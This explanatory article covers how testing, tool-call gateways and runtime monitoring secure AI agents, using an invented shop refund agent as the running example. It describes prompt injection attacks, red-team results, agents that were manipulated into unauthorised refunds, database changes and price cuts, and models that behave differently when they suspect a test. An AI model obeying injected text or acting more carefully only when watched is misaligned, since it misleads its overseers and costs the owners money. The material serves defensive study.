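# How testing, gateways and runtime protection divide the work of securing AI agents

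## AI agents and the three jobs of securing them

An AI agent is a language model, together with the software around it, that carries out tasks by acting on other systems. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it, an agent looks up records, moves money or sends messages itself, and it chooses its own steps. Securing an agent means keeping its actions within what its owner would accept, even when someone tries to mislead the model.

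Owners secure AI agents mainly with three kinds of control. In adversarial testing, also known as red teaming, people working for the owner attack the agent before release to find out how it fails. An inline gateway sits between the agent and its tools and decides on each request before it takes effect. Runtime protection uses records of what the running agent read, requested and did to detect and contain trouble.

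A single invented example will carry the explanation: a shop's customer-service agent that can read orders, issue refunds and send email.

### From a customer's message to a refund

Suppose a customer writes that the kettle in order 4417 arrived cracked and asks for a $60 refund. The message goes first to the harness, the software that runs the model in a loop, passes it information and executes the actions it requests. The harness assembles a prompt from the shop's standing instructions, the customer's message and a list of available tools with the arguments each takes. The model's reply contains a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with stated arguments. Here the function is an order lookup and the argument is 4417.

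The model has no connection to the order database, so the harness reads the request, applies any permission checks built into it, runs the lookup, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The prompt now includes the order record (one kettle, $60, delivered on Tuesday, no earlier refund), and the model requests a refund of $60 on order 4417. The payment system confirms the refund. On the next pass, the model requests an email to the customer. On the following pass it requests nothing, so the harness ends the loop. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) describes the same cycle in general terms and adds a last step, in which the harness keeps the sequence of replies, calls and results for later inspection.

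The order system, the payment provider and the mail service probably come from three different companies. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard that lets agents find and call tools on tool servers, so the shop does not need a custom connection for each tool. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, created MCP and has since donated it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, according to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026).

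Definitions of "harness" vary. Anthropic uses the word for the instructions and guardrails that the model operates under, and counts tools and environment as separate components. Liu uses it for everything that mediates between the model's output and an external action, including memory and recovery after an interruption. The wider definition is more useful for security because it covers the point at which the model's output triggers a refund. It also explains why the shop can learn little from the model's own test results, since the model's developer has never seen the shop's refund tool or the spending limit in its payment settings. Liu cites a benchmark, WildClawBench, that holds the tasks and workspace constant while changing the harness, and argues that evaluating the model alone is not enough to judge a deployed agent.

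### When the message persuades the model

Everything the model reads reaches it as one run of text, including the shop's instructions, the customer's complaint and any notes in the order record. Prompt injection is text in material such as the complaint or the notes that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. Someone other than the customer may have written it, for example in a forwarded email or a document that the agent opens. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to violate its safety policies. The distinction matters for the shop because an agent can pay out an undeserved refund while writing only polite, harmless prose.

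Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary web form and the database runs them. Developers prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never executes the input. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models have no place for such a separation. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and it processes the shop's rules and a stranger's email in the same way. Detectors, special training and markings around untrusted text lower the odds of a successful attack, but they add a distinction between instructions and data that the model itself lacks. He therefore calls the model an "inherently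 confusable deputy", after "confused deputy", an older term for a privileged program that an outsider manipulates into using its privileges for them.

Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI's similar view that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Both views are expert judgements about how current models work, not proofs. There is also evidence that training helps. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most of the attacks OpenAI knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. But the same post describes an attack from 2025 that worked in half of OpenAI's trials with one user request. A shop should plan for a failure rate that falls over time but does not reach zero.

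These failures are awkward to deal with because the agent already has permission to take the harmful action. An ordinary software flaw lets a program do something its design forbids, such as showing one customer's order to another. Once the flaw is noticed, a programmer can find the faulty line and repair it. Suppose instead that a shop allows its agent to refund up to $100 without approval, and a message persuades the model to refund a kettle that was never cracked. The resulting tool call contains a real order, an amount under the limit and a valid credential, so every field is identical to that of an honest request. The payment system works as intended when it issues the refund, so there is no faulty line to repair.

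*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) lists among the main risks of agents the use of legitimate tools in harmful sequences that stay "in policy" and within the right permissions. The slide deck is by a board director of the GenAI Security Project, part of the security community OWASP. The possible loss from such misuse therefore depends more on what the agent is allowed to do than on how clever the attacker's message is. As a rule of thumb, David C estimates the possible damage as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang observe that the same string of text can be harmless in a sandboxed chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

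The shop still has to decide how far to cut the agent's permissions. David C relays a simple rule from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, this would prevent the loss, but it would also stop the agent from issuing refunds, because its job is to read messages from customers, who have no right to issue refunds to themselves. OpenAI's post starts from an almost identical case, a support worker who can issue refunds and whom some customers will try to deceive. Employers expect some deception and set fixed limits on what the worker can do, and OpenAI recommends asking what limits a human in the agent's position would have.

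That is the more practical advice for a shop that has decided to use a refund agent, though it means accepting some loss as a running cost. A limit also covers only the cases its author thought of. Two hundred false claims of $60 each would all pass under the $100 limit and cost the shop $12,000.

### Three jobs and four questions

Testing, gateways and runtime protection each address a different part of this problem. Four questions bring out the differences.

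| Job | When does it act? | What does it see? | What does it produce? | What can it never establish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing | Before release, and again after changes | The agent's behaviour under the attacks that testers tried | Reproducible failures and an attack success rate | That an untried attack would fail |
| Inline gateway | Between a request and its effect | One requested action, its arguments and any context that reaches the gateway | A decision to allow, refuse or hold for approval | That the reason behind an allowed request is true |
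| Runtime protection | Once the agent is running and has begun to act | Recorded steps, across many tasks and over time | Alerts, containment and evidence for repairs | That nothing harmful happened outside the records |

Testing is a form of sampling. The shop's testers might send 500 false damage claims to a copy of the agent that has no real money behind it, and find that 20 of them produce a refund. This gives them 20 failures to study and an attack success rate (the share of attempts that reach their goal) of 4%. Even a rate of zero would describe only those 500 messages, and an attack can be rephrased in infinite ways, as David C remarks of filters that block known phrases. The agent also changes after the test. Modalavalasa (2026), in *Three Landscapes, One Security Shift*, points out that a tool can alter its behaviour, or another team can add a tool server, without any change to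 the agent's code. Modalavalasa works for Straiker, a company that sells continuous testing, but the observation holds whether or not the shop buys it.

The gateway handles real requests, one at a time. It can compare the $60 with the limit and with the price on the order, and it can refuse a second refund for the same kettle. Its great advantage is that it does not need to work out whether somebody has manipulated the model. OpenAI's Safe Url mechanism has the same advantage. When ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, the mechanism either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission. But a gateway cannot inspect the kettle, so if the claim is false and the request satisfies every policy (a machine-readable rule on which actions to allow, refuse or hold), the gateway will let the refund through.

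Runtime protection can detect patterns that no single request would reveal, such as two hundred refunds in one night to accounts that all opened in the same week. It might respond by suspending the refund tool and passing the traces, which are the linked records of each task, to someone who can work out what happened. David C recommends recording enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output, and watching failed tool calls in particular, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. An alert on those failed calls may come before any money is lost. Usually, though, some refunds have already gone through, and containment limits how many follow.

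Sotiropoulos divides the main mitigations differently, into "prevent", which includes narrow tool permissions and approval of individual actions, and "detect", which includes logging and red teaming. This works as a checklist, but it groups red teaming, which uses invented attacks, with logging, which monitors real customers. The two reveal different things and require different people. Anthropic's own list of defences begins with training the model to recognise injections, which is important but is the job of the model's developer. A shop that rents its model can choose a better one, but otherwise has to rely on testing the agent, restricting its actions and watching what it does.

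### Older practice and the market for products

All three jobs have precedents in conventional security. In a penetration test, a company pays people to break into its systems and report how they did it. A firewall allows or blocks network traffic according to rules. Endpoint detection software records what programs do on laptops and servers, so a security team can cut off a machine that behaves suspiciously. Vendors use similar terms for AI security products. The product descriptions in OWASP's *AI Security Landscape*, an online directory, include "adversarial penetration testing" for agents, an "LLM Firewall", and "detection and response" for applications built on language models.

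Terms borrowed from conventional security fit AI agents unevenly. A network firewall reads fields with a fixed meaning, such as an address or a port number, whereas many "AI firewalls" have to judge from a text's wording whether it is an attack. OpenAI reports that such filters do not usually catch fully developed attacks, since the task amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. A gateway that compares a refund with a limit is closer to a network firewall in this respect than most products sold as AI firewalls. Endpoint detection has a similar difficulty, because it is good at spotting programs that don't belong on a machine, and the refund agent is supposed to be there. On the testing side, OWASP's *AI security testing* treats AI red teaming as a separate subject and leaves conventional penetration testing to the existing literature.

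OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, publishes free security guidance, and its generative AI project has made the most systematic attempt to map this market. In March 2026 it issued the *AI Security Solutions Landscape for Agentic AI Q2 2026* and a companion document on language-model applications, and in April it added the *AI Security Solutions Landscape For AI and Agentic Red Teaming Q2 2026*. The landscapes sort products by the stage of an application's lifecycle at which a team would use them. The online directory has nine stages: scope and plan (45 entries), augment and fine-tune data (27), develop and experiment (55), test and evaluate (110), release (23), deploy (59), operate (85), monitor (93) and govern (71).

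These figures total 568, but the directory has fewer than 280 entries, so the average product is listed under about two stages. OWASP says the directory is neither comprehensive nor an endorsement. Some of the listed vendors, including Straiker and NeuralTrust, also sponsor the project, as OWASP (2026) announced in March.

Lifecycle stages show a buyer when a product is used, but they are less helpful for understanding what it would do with a refund request. A gateway and a monitoring system both run while the agent is serving customers, so both can reasonably be listed under "operate", and the red teaming landscape extends testing over the whole lifecycle. There is also no agreed set of stages. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang use eight, four of which end before anyone connects the model to a document store or a tool.

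The confusion is worst around the word "runtime". Agent Security Index, a directory that describes itself as independent of vendors, uses the category "agent runtime security" for platforms that both watch what agents do and enforce policy. It lists an F5 product that offers "runtime guardrails" in a separate category, for firewalls and guardrails. Straiker sells guardrails that block an agent's tool calls, and promises customers "runtime protection". The Agent Control Standard, which OWASP (2026) announced in September, extends the project's guidance toward "runtime enforcement", and enforcement is largely what a gateway does. These uses of the word are defensible, since a gateway does operate at run time. But a shop that buys "runtime protection" cannot tell from the name whether the product blocks a bad refund or reports it.

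From here on, runtime protection means detection and response based on runtime telemetry, the records of what a running agent read, requested and did. It does not include the gateway. For most products, the test is whether the component could have stopped the first bad refund before the payment system received the request. If so, it is doing a gateway's job, whatever the vendor calls it. Some products can do that and also suspend the agent when the fortieth refund looks odd. A shop that buys one of these has bought two controls and must configure and test both.

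## Adversarial testing before release

Before attacking the shop's agent, the testers list each tool it can use, the arguments the tool accepts, the credentials behind it and any limits on its use. This agent has an order lookup, a refund tool with a $100 limit and an email tool. Making the list may reveal unexpected permissions, for example that the email tool can write to any address and not only to the customer on the order. Testers can only test agents they know about, and many organisations cannot list the agents they run, according to Tigera's *AI Red Team Agents Automate Attacks on your AI Agents*. Tigera has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells software that finds unregistered agents.

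### From threat model to report

The threat model is a description of who might attack and what they can see and change. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe seven types of attacker. The obvious one for the shop is a customer who sends messages and reads the replies, but the list also includes people who control material the agent will read later, suppliers who could tamper with a tool, and employees with privileged access. Testing with only customer messages doesn't show whether the agent can resist the other types.

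For each attacker, the testers choose goals they can check afterwards. "Obtain a second refund on an order that already has one" is suitable because it corresponds to one tool call with particular arguments, while "make the agent misbehave" is too vague to check.

The attacks then run against a copy of the agent. The copy needs the same model version, instructions, harness and tools as the real agent, but a payment system that moves no money and a mail server that delivers nothing. Someone has to confirm that the copy is isolated, since test runs have reached real systems before. It also helps if the copy looks real to the model, and plausible names, orders and delivery dates are easy to add. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that they were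 under evaluation more often than Anthropic's other recent models did, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, the measured failure rate will be too low.

OpenAI has also tested a live system, an AI-run vending machine in its own office. It had the machine attacked by GPT-Red, a model it trains to find prompt injection weaknesses automatically, after GPT-Red had practised in simulation. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-Red cut one item's price to $0.50, listed an expensive item for the same amount and cancelled another customer's order. Such effects clearly show that an attack worked, but the method suits only systems whose owner has agreed to it and can undo the damage.

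An attack success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts to mislead agents. Participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted 67,634. The judges accepted 8,648 as successes, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. The paper uses the rate per attempt.

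After each attempt, the testers check whether the harmful action occurred. For the shop, this means checking the payment records, because the agent's reply may report a refund it never requested or omit one it issued. In 39 of the competition's 41 scenarios, software compared the agent's actions with the action the attacker wanted. In nearly all scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final reply also concealed it from the user. This requirement makes sense in a study of hidden attacks, but it lowers the success rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its official rate was 8.5%. The 16% figure would matter more to the shop, because an undeserved refund costs it $60 whether or not the agent's reply mentions the refund.

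Severity depends on both the size of the loss and how easily someone can cause it. An attack that obtains a $60 refund one time in ten is less serious than one that emails the shop's customer records to a stranger one time in a thousand. Severity also depends on whether the shop can undo the action, since it can sometimes recover a refund but cannot recall an email.

Finally, the testers write a report that lets someone else reproduce the failures. It gives the model version, settings, tools, permissions and gateway policies, the number of attempts at each goal, and the traces of successful attempts. NIST, the American standards agency, suggests that evaluators who cannot share transcripts might still disclose the configurations they used and how they reviewed the transcripts. The report should also say how often each attack works when repeated. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful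 attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, the attacks worked at least half the time but not always. An attack that fails once after a fix may therefore still work on another attempt. The shop can turn confirmed failures into gateway policies.

### Testing the model, the agent and the gateway

Some tests cover only the model, without the agent. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that Cisco sent 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 prompts in longer conversations to 15 models from five developers. The attack success rate ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% in conversations. The ranking of the models also changed. The rate for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 3.6% to 16.2%, while the rate for Amazon's Nova Micro fell from 64.9% to 30.9%. Such results can help the shop choose a model and are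 a good reason to include long conversations in its own test. But these models had no refund tool, so the shop cannot use Cisco's figures to estimate how often its agent would pay out.

For that, the testers need the agent with its harness, instructions and tools. They turn the gateway off, or set it to allow everything, so they can see every harmful request the model makes. The result is evidence about this agent, in this configuration, under these attacks. The public competition was fairly close to such a test because its models used tools, many of them simulated. But its tools and instructions differed from the shop's, so its results are better evidence for comparing models than for predicting the shop's losses.

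Testing with the gateway switched on shows how much harm gets through. Suppose the shop repeats the 500 false damage claims, 20 of which produced a refund, with a gateway that holds refunds over $50 for approval. If 14 of the 20 exceed $50, only six go straight through, and the attack success rate drops from 4% to 1.2%. The other 14 wait for an employee, and the test has not measured how many the employee would approve. The shop should keep both percentages. With only the lower one, it might not realise that the model was still as easy to persuade, and that raising the threshold to $100 would let all 20 refunds through again.

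Developers publish similar comparisons for their own products. Anthropic tested its browser agent with an automated attacker that adapts and gets 100 attempts per environment. The attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 was 8.0% without added safeguards, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Those safeguards are part of Anthropic's browser product, so a shop that uses the same model for a refund agent cannot count on the 1.4% rate.

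### What an attack success rate can establish

The shop's 20 successful attacks in 500 attempts give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.5% to 6% for the attack success rate, provided the attempts are independent and resemble the attacks the shop will face.

The true success rate of an attack can be above zero even if every test attempt fails. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). When n is large, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So 0 successes in 300 attempts gives an upper bound of about 1%. The shop would need 3,000 attempts without a success to lower the bound to 0.1%.

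FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks on each of four models and found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, according to its announcement *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). If the attacks are treated as a random sample, this puts the rate of universal jailbreaks among such attacks below about 0.3% for these two models. The bound does not cover less general jailbreaks. FAR.AI called a jailbreak universal only if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area, so many attacks could have succeeded on individual requests. FAR.AI also ran 500 expert-guided attacks and found no universal jailbreak of either model. Because experts do not choose attacks at random, adding those 500 to the sample would not tighten the bound in any simple way.

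If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Attempts are not independent when an attacker uses earlier replies to improve later ones, or when testers reword a single message. Three hundred rewordings tend to succeed or fail together, so they give much less information than 300 different attacks. In the competition, one participant produced 63 nearly identical successful attacks, which between them worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

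Some developers now publish success rates for repeated attempts, which can be compared with the formula. The table uses results for Claude models from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat, and Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The last column shows the success rate for repeated attempts that the single-attempt rate would imply if attempts were independent.

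| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, prompt injection benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, same benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8, prompt injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5, same benchmark as Opus 4.8 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

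In every row, repetition helped the attacker less than the formula predicts, likely because some targets are much weaker than others. If attacks always failed against half the targets and succeeded 9.4% of the time against the other half, the average success rate per attempt would be 4.7%, as it was for Opus 4.5. The success rate after ten attempts would be 31%, and it could never exceed 50%. A low average could therefore hide one goal that attackers reach easily, so the shop should ask for the number of attempts and successes at each goal.

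### Competitions and system cards

Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition Dziemian and colleagues analyse, held an earlier one in March and April 2025. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to elicit 44 harmful behaviours from 22 models, and Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes, or 3.4%. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, describe these as violations of the agents' deployment policies. The success rate was close to the 3.2% in the later competition, but the similarity means little because the models, the goals and the definition of success had all changed.

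The later competition's published analysis is more detailed. An attacker controlled part of one item the agent would read, such as an email, a file or a web page. The attacker could see the conversation up to that point and knew which action to aim for. The agent then had a single turn, in which it could make several tool calls. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, 8.5% of about 19,600. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that called tools, as the shop's does, at 4.82%, compared with 3.13% for agents that operated a computer through its screen and 2.51% for coding agents.

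Although only 0.5% of attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded, participants got it to carry out 13 of the 37 harmful behaviours in the main rounds at least once. They got Gemini 2.5 Pro to carry out all 37. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) contributed to the analysis, and its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* emphasises that every model failed at least once.

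Dziemian and colleagues regard their figures as an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, because real attackers usually know less about the agent. But the shop's customers can continue the conversation after a refusal, so the true figure for its agent could be higher or lower. The confidence intervals also understate the uncertainty, because participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. The interval for tool-calling agents, for example, runs only from 4.68% to 4.96%.

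Newer models do better in their developers' own reports. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the document published before release to describe the model and its tests, compares attack success rates after 15 attempts. As Schneier quotes it, the rate was 2.0% for Opus 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also recorded no successful attacks on its browser agent in 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. VentureBeat reports a rate of 31.5% per attempt for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, across 129 browser environments before safeguards engaged. The improvement is impressive even if the conditions differed. By the 3/n rule, though, zero in 129 leaves up to 2.3% of similar scenarios open to attack, and the result applies to Anthropic's own software.

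OpenAI's figures depend heavily on the route of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, but OpenAI uses GPT-Red's attacks to train its models, so a good result against that attacker is expected. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that attacks succeeded more often when they arrived through tools and external content. The shop's agent is exposed to both routes.

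Results from different developers are hard to compare because each chooses its own attacks, settings and unit of counting. VentureBeat gives the example of a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks on one kind of input, which cannot be compared with Anthropic's 31.5% against an attacker that adapted. A common test is more useful for choosing a model. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that in one such test, Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, new in late 2026, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. A gap that large should decide a purchase, unlike the 0.2-point gap between Argon and the runner-up, Gemini 4 Carbon, at 2.5%.

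### Tests of customer-facing agents

Milliman's *Securing AI agents* (2026) describes a test of an agent similar to the shop's. Milliman, a consulting firm, built a fictional travel assistant that books holidays in Cornwall and can read and write a hotel database. Its main protection was a guardrail that screened each user message by topic. DeepKeep, a company that sells red teaming and runtime protection, attacked the agent through its public endpoint, without access to the code. Software ran a large number of attacks, and DeepKeep's researchers carried out the harder conversations by hand.

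They recorded nine findings. Among other things, the agent inserted fake records, changed the structure of the hotel database, disclosed what appeared to be another person's booking, and called an outside service until it reached its usage limit. It also confirmed a free night that nobody had authorised. A guardrail that checks the topic of a message could not stop any of this, because the messages appeared to be about travel. The agent lacked a check on its tool calls. Milliman does not say how many attempts DeepKeep made, so the findings show which failures are possible but not how often they occur. The published evidence for the free night is the agent's own confirmation, which is weaker than a booking record.

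Milliman then tested DeepKeep's firewall on user messages. It blocked 94% of attacks and wrongly blocked 4% of legitimate requests. Without the number of messages, we cannot calculate confidence intervals for these percentages. If the 94% rate holds, an attacker would need 12 independent attempts for a better than even chance of getting one message past the firewall. Because this firewall screened user messages, it would not have checked the false notice in one hotel's database record that led the agent to tell a later user that competing hotels had lost their licences.

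General Analysis, a start-up that sells adversarial testing, says that in March 2026 its automated attacker persuaded 50 of 55 live customer-service agents to give away more than $10 million in "fabricated perks", in about three minutes each. The original source is the company's press release announcing a $10 million funding round. General Analysis does not explain there how it chose the 55 agents, what counted as giving something away, or whether any business actually issued a gift card. Tigera repeats the claim in stronger terms, describing 50 compromised bots with "real tool access".

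The claim may well be true of what the bots said. Promises can also be expensive. In 2024, as Milliman recalls, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada honour a fare that its chatbot had invented. But promising a gift card is a different failure from making a tool call that issues one, and the press release does not establish that the bots did the latter. The result is evidence that many live agents are easy to persuade, but 91% is not a sound estimate of the rate of undeserved refunds.

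### When results expire

A test result applies to the configuration the testers attacked, and changing the model can invalidate all of it. A newer model can be less safe than the one it replaces. Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's coding tests, according to VentureBeat. Changing a setting can matter as much as changing the version. In Cisco's tests, turning on reasoning mode cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast from 88.3% to 43.5%. The shop should retest when it changes the model or its settings, and should ask its supplier for notice of updates.

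Other changes affect only some of the test results. New wording in the shop's standing instructions can alter how the agent responds to any message, so the testers need to repeat the attacks on the agent. A new or altered tool can give attackers new goals. If the shop raises the refund limit from $100 to $500, attacks may be no more likely to succeed, but each success costs the shop more, so the severity ratings are out of date. If the gateway policy changes, the testers need to run a new test with the gateway switched on.

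Replaying old attacks is an easy first step after a change, but it can give false reassurance. When Dziemian and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 with a sample of attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, none worked. Participants had nevertheless found other attacks that beat Opus 4.5, and these succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. A team that moves to a stronger model needs new attacks as well as its old collection.

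Testing also needs enough attempts to detect a difference before and after a change. Cisco proposes that developers hold back a model for review if it gets more than three percentage points worse against the most successful kinds of attack, according to SC Media. A team could adopt a similar rule. But with 100 attempts before a change and 100 after, a rise from 4% to 7% could easily be chance. With 500 attempts each time, the same rise would be just large enough to distinguish from chance.

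Test results also go out of date when the shop changes nothing, because attackers improve. Help Net Security reports that in a replica of an earlier prompt injection contest, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human testers had succeeded in only a small share of the same set. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (Deng, Gui and Zhang, 2026) treats red teaming as a continuous process. A small shop could run a full test before each major change, a short one every few months, and an extra one whenever someone publishes a successful attack on a similar agent.

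## How an inline gateway decides on a tool call

In the shop's test, 20 false damage claims led the model to request a refund. The gateway's rules must block as many such requests as possible without blocking refunds for customers whose kettles did arrive cracked.

### The path of a refund request

When the model generates a tool call for $60 on order 4417, the harness passes it to the gateway, which first identifies the agent and the customer. The agent proves its identity with a credential from the shop. The gateway takes the customer's identity from the login session rather than the model's output, which a persuasive message could change.

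The gateway has already used these identities once, when the agent requested its list of tools. The software company Red Hat describes this step in *Advanced authentication and authorization for MCP Gateway* (2025), about a gateway that puts several MCP tool servers behind one address. One component writes the tools the user may call into a signed list, and another removes all other tools from the reply. In the example, a developer called Alice gets four tools from three servers. The shop could hide the refund tool in the same way until a customer has logged in. A model can still request a tool that isn't on its list, so the gateway checks the permission again when the call arrives.

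The checks in Red Hat's example cover the user, the server and the tool's name, but not the amount, so a $6 refund and a $6,000 refund would get the same decision. To tell them apart, the gateway has to parse the arguments. It confirms that the order number and the amount are present and valid, and that "60" means dollars and not cents. It then looks up facts that aren't in the request, such as the order's price and any earlier refunds.

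The gateway evaluates the policy using these facts and reaches one of four results. It can allow the request and forward it, or refuse it and return an error. It can modify the request, for example by replacing the recipient of an email with the address on the order. It can also place an approval hold, which suspends the action until a person accepts or rejects it. Red Hat's gateway modifies requests to protect credentials. It swaps the user's broad access token for one that works on a single tool server, so a malicious server cannot use the token elsewhere.

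When a gateway refuses a tool call, the error should give the reason, since the agent has to decide what to do next. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a gateway that returns the name of the rule and the sentence of written policy it is based on, so the agent can look for a permitted alternative.

If the gateway allows the refund, the payment system's reply travels back through it. The gateway can remove card details before the model reads them, screen the text for instructions, and record that order 4417 has been refunded. Later decisions may depend on such facts, so it matters where they come from. NOMOS accepts facts from tool results and from the user, but never from the model, so if the model says a manager has approved the refund, that has no effect. The shop needs to be stricter still, because its user may be the attacker. It can accept a customer's confirmation that they want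 a refund, but shouldn't rely on the customer's word that they are entitled to one.

Finally, the gateway logs the request, the facts it used, the version of the rule and the decision. These logs are also useful for runtime protection.

The component that decides on a tool call is often separate from the one that enforces the decision. Security engineers call them the policy decision point and the policy enforcement point. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system that works this way. Code around each tool suspends the call, sends it to a central monitor, and runs the tool only if the monitor permits it. The shop could then change its refund limit in one place and have it apply everywhere. But a refusal has no effect if the enforcement code ignores it or the action bypasses that code. Palumbo and colleagues therefore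 guarantee compliance only when every relevant action passes through the enforcement code and the monitor's facts are accurate.

### A rule that holds large refunds

The shop's refund policy fits in a few lines of an invented notation:

```
issue_refund(order, amount):
  refuse unless order.customer = session.customer
  refuse unless amount <= order.price - order.refunded
  hold   unless amount <= 50
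  allow
```

The gateway reads from the top and stops at the first line that applies. The first call is for a $60 refund on order 4417. The customer matches, and the kettle cost $60 and had no earlier refund, so neither "refuse" line applies. But the refund is over $50, so the gateway holds the request and sends the order and the complaint to an employee. The second call is for an $18 refund on order 4431, for a mug that cost $18. It meets all three conditions, so the gateway forwards it at once.

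The word "unless" matters when a fact is missing. Suppose the order system fails to return a price. Under the rule "refuse if the amount exceeds the price", the request may go through because the gateway cannot establish that the amount is too high. The rule "refuse unless the amount is within the price" blocks the request. Yu and colleagues likewise distinguish prohibitions, which let a call pass when the supporting fact is missing, from preconditions, which block it.

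An approval should also apply to one particular call, because an agent that retries on its own can end up doing something quite different from what the person approved. In NOMOS, a confirmation covers only one attempt, even if that attempt fails. In one test, a booking failed because of a formatting error and the agent silently tried again. The gateway blocked the second attempt because the user had confirmed only the first.

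The shop's rule would still allow two refunds of $30 on the same kettle, although together they exceed the $50 threshold. Comparing `amount + order.refunded` with the threshold prevents this for a single order, but a customer could still get past the rule by spreading false claims over several orders.

### Rules that check one call

The simplest gateways apply fixed rules to one call at a time, perhaps using a few stored facts such as whether the user has confirmed. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) wrote four such rules for the airline part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a written policy. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids. In 78% of the failures, the database ended up wrong without any tool reporting an error.

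The rules check the database before each change, for example to see whether a booking qualifies for cancellation. They raised the task success of gpt-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 conversations. A repeat with 750 conversations gave almost the same gain. Blocking an action can raise task success here because a forbidden cancellation fails the task as well as breaking the policy. In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation. Agents with the rules handled it correctly in all 16 runs, compared with at most one in 16 without them. The rule prevents the error because it relies on the database instead of what the customer says.

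The rules varied greatly in quality. A correct run would also have avoided all 161 calls that the cancellation rule blocked, but only 2 of the 42 that the baggage rule blocked. Reddy and colleagues attribute almost all the improvement to the cancellation rule, although removing it from a set of five rules lowered success by only two percentage points. They also wrote and tested the rules on the same tasks, so the gain on new tasks could be smaller. The gain also depended on the choice of tasks, rising from 12 points to 30 on eight tasks chosen for this kind of failure.

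Writing rules by hand takes an engineer's time, so NOMOS uses a language model to draft them from a written policy. Ordinary code then repairs or rejects the drafts that cannot work. Applying the finished rules takes about three microseconds per decision and doesn't require a model call. On τ²-bench, with a small open-weight model as the agent, the rules cut the share of database changes that violated the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% on the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on the retail tasks.

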